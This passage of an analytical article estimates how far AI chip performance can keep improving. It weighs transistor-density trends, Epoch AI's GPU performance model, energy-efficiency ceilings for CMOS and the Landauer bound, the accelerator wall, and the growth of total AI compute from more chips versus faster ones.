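Progress has been slower than that. The density of TSMC's 2 nm process of 2025 is three times the figure that Keller quoted in 2019. This amounts to a doubling every 3.6 years, though the two figures come from different manufacturers.

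Finished GPUs give a somewhat better result. NVIDIA's 2017 chip had about 26 million transistors per square millimetre. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate an average area of 10,175 square nanometres per transistor for the 2022 H100, or 98 million transistors per square millimetre. The B200 has about 130 million, and Rubin would have about 210 million if its dies are the same size. Density would then have grown eightfold in nine years, doubling every three years.

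At these rates, a hundredfold gain takes 20 to 24 years, and the fiftyfold gain that Intel's engineers had a plan for takes 17 to 21 years. To reach a hundredfold gain by 2035, manufacturers would have to double the density of the 2 nm process every two years from 2025, for a 32-fold increase.

Their roadmaps do not project this. TSMC announced in April 2025 that its A14 process, planned for 2028, would fit about 20% more logic into the same area than its 2 nm process. If that gain takes three years, density is doubling only every 11 years. In the 2022 edition of the industry's international roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, the distance between neighbouring gates falls from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. Shrinking every dimension in that proportion would increase density only 1.6-fold.

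Further large gains therefore depend on stacking, as Keller's plan did. Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor, and the Belgian research centre imec expects manufacturers to start placing one type on top of the other in the early 2030s. This could nearly double the density of some circuits, but only once. Density has kept rising, as Keller predicted, but more slowly than he expected.

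### A ceiling from transistor size

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, tries to calculate where progress ends, using a model fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The model predicts speed from transistor size and the number of cores. In the model, transistors shrink at their historical rate until they reach a limit, probably between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The number of cores then keeps growing until each core has the minimum number of transistors it needs to work.

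The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. The model predicted that progress would end between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second. It did not include three-dimensional designs or the matrix units that give AI chips most of their speed.

Rubin performs 130 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, which is already within the predicted range. If 32-bit speed keeps doubling every 33 months, it will reach the top of the range around 2034. The forecast could still turn out right, but it is almost useless for predicting how fast chips will run AI, since Rubin is about 270 times as fast at 4-bit operations, even without sparsity.

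The model also has a serious weakness: it applies a physical limit to "process size", which is only the nominal length in a node's name. Epoch AI justified this by showing that this length had shrunk along with the transistors' smallest dimension, but manufacturers can call a process 0.7 nm without reaching any physical limit.

Its two factors are not independent either. The number of cores alone explained 94% of the variation in speed, on a logarithmic scale, and transistor size alone explained 51%. Smaller transistors make room for more cores. A forecaster who treats the number of cores as a separate source of growth has to explain where the extra ones will fit once transistors stop shrinking.

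### A ceiling from energy

Ho and colleagues instead asked how many operations a chip could ever perform per joule. Their answer applies to CMOS, the type of circuit in practically all digital chips. An operation costs energy in two ways, by switching transistors and by charging the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, N the number of transistors that switch per operation, C the capacitance per unit length of wire, L the average length of a wire and V the supply voltage. N appears in both terms on the assumption that there is one wire for each transistor that switches.

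None of these quantities has a known minimum, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range. N runs from 30 to 3,000 for a 4-bit operation, V from 0.1 to 0.6 volts and L from 12.5 to 190 nanometres. They drew values at random from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4,700 trillion 4-bit operations per joule.

With every input at the middle of its range, the transistors and the wires use nearly the same amount of energy. Because the two amounts are added together, eliminating either one's energy use would only roughly double the efficiency. If every input took its least favourable value, the limit would be about 23 trillion operations per joule. With the most favourable values, it would be about a million trillion. These extremes are very unlikely, but the standard deviation of the estimate is still a factor of five.

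Ho and colleagues put the central estimate at 207 times the H100's energy efficiency. They assumed that a 4-bit operation takes one-sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, which is roughly true for multiplication alone. On that assumption, the H100's 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule are equivalent to about 23 trillion 4-bit ones.

Real chips have not achieved that. Blackwell Ultra performs about 11 trillion 4-bit operations per joule without sparsity, and Jalapeño performs 19 trillion, based on 13,400 trillion operations per second at 700 watts. Much of a chip's energy goes into moving data, and that energy falls in proportion to the number of bits, not to its square. The ceiling is about 250 times Jalapeño's efficiency and 440 times Blackwell Ultra's. Chips several years newer than the H100 are thus further below the ceiling than the H100 seemed to be.

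This ceiling hardly affects the moderate forecasts for 2034, but it does affect simple extrapolation. The B200 performs about 8 trillion 4-bit operations per joule without sparsity, and the ceiling is 560 times higher. If power stayed the same and speed doubled every year, chips would reach the ceiling in about 2033. If speed doubled every two years, they would reach it in about 2042. If the ceiling were wrong by a factor of five, the first date would move by only 2.3 years and the second by 4.6. A rough ceiling can therefore be quite useful for forecasting a fast trend, but the growth rate matters more for a slow one.

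The ceiling also depends on Ho and colleagues' assumption that a chip loses nearly all the energy stored in a transistor or wire whenever it switches. Adiabatic circuits, which recover some of that energy, could exceed the ceiling, as could analogue chips and chips that calculate inside their memory. These technologies would add new factors, but none has yet replaced ordinary digital chips for running large AI models. Number formats shorter than 4 bits would also raise the ceiling, because each operation would need fewer transistors.

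A much higher ceiling comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a 4-bit operation erased 30 bits, one for each transistor in the lowest estimate above, the bound would allow about 12 million trillion operations per joule. That is some 600,000 times the efficiency of Jalapeño. Even if efficiency doubled every 14 months, as it did between 2012 and 2024, chips would need more than 22 years to get there.

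In practice they would have to stop well before that, because storing a bit reliably in a transistor takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. The Landauer bound also applies only to operations that erase information, and although it is the firmest of these limits, it is the least useful for forecasting the next decade.

### A wall for specialised chips

In 2019 the computer architects Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argued that specialised chips would hit an "accelerator wall". Specialisation means finding a better use for a given number of transistors. Once the number of transistors on a chip stops growing, designers have fewer new arrangements to try, and their gains diminish.

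NVIDIA's record since then fits the argument better than the size of the gains suggests. From the V100 of 2017 to the B200, speed rose 160-fold while the number of transistors rose tenfold, so speed per transistor rose 16-fold. The change from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for fourfold of this, and sparsity for twofold. Faster clocks, higher power and all other design improvements together account for only the remaining twofold. Progress continued mostly because AI developers accepted lower-precision and sparse arithmetic, which one would not predict from an analysis of fixed tasks.

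Comparing chips of the same generation also suggests that further specialisation brings only modest gains. OpenAI designed Jalapeño solely for running models, and its peak 4-bit efficiency is 1.8 times that of Blackwell Ultra, a more flexible chip. GPUs already get much of the benefit of specialisation from their matrix units. Peak figures may understate Jalapeño's advantage, though, because its designers focused on moving data efficiently, and OpenAI says the chip beats NVIDIA's on real workloads that need fast responses.

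### Better chips and more chips

The total computing power available for AI can keep growing quickly even if individual chips stop improving quickly. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate at roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100. The recent figures include no Rubin chips because NVIDIA had not recorded any sales of them by July 2026.

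New capacity is the number of chips sold times their average speed, so logarithms can split its growth between the two. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore 21% faster. On this logarithmic measure, 72% of the growth came from more chips and 28% from faster ones. This was a single quarter in which buyers moved to a more powerful model, so it is weak evidence about the long-run rate.

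The split between faster chips and more chips is a rougher estimate for the whole market. If the average chip improves as fast as NVIDIA's 16-bit arithmetic has, by about 62% a year, then 2.5-fold annual growth in capacity requires 54% more chips every year, and each source supplies about half of the growth. If chip speed instead doubled only every 3.3 years, manufacturers would have to double the number of chips every year to sustain the same growth. After five years they would be selling about 35 times as many chips as at the start, compared with 9 times as many at the present rate of improvement. They would also need the factories, memory and electricity for all of those chips.

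How much better hardware is depends on the metric here as well. The 4.6-fold growth on Li's index for running AI agents (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) was about 1.8 times the growth in 8-bit arithmetic. The difference came from chips better suited to the work. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that the Blackwell family supplied 73% of the capacity on the index but only half of the arithmetic. For the same amount of arithmetic, Blackwell chips therefore supplied 2.7 times as much capacity on the index as all the others.

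Growth on the index is likely to slow even if sales keep rising. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew 4.6-fold. The total cannot keep growing faster than the additions do, so its growth rate should fall towards theirs. Growth in the additions may slow too, because Epoch AI expects Rubin to bring a much smaller gain per GPU than Blackwell did.
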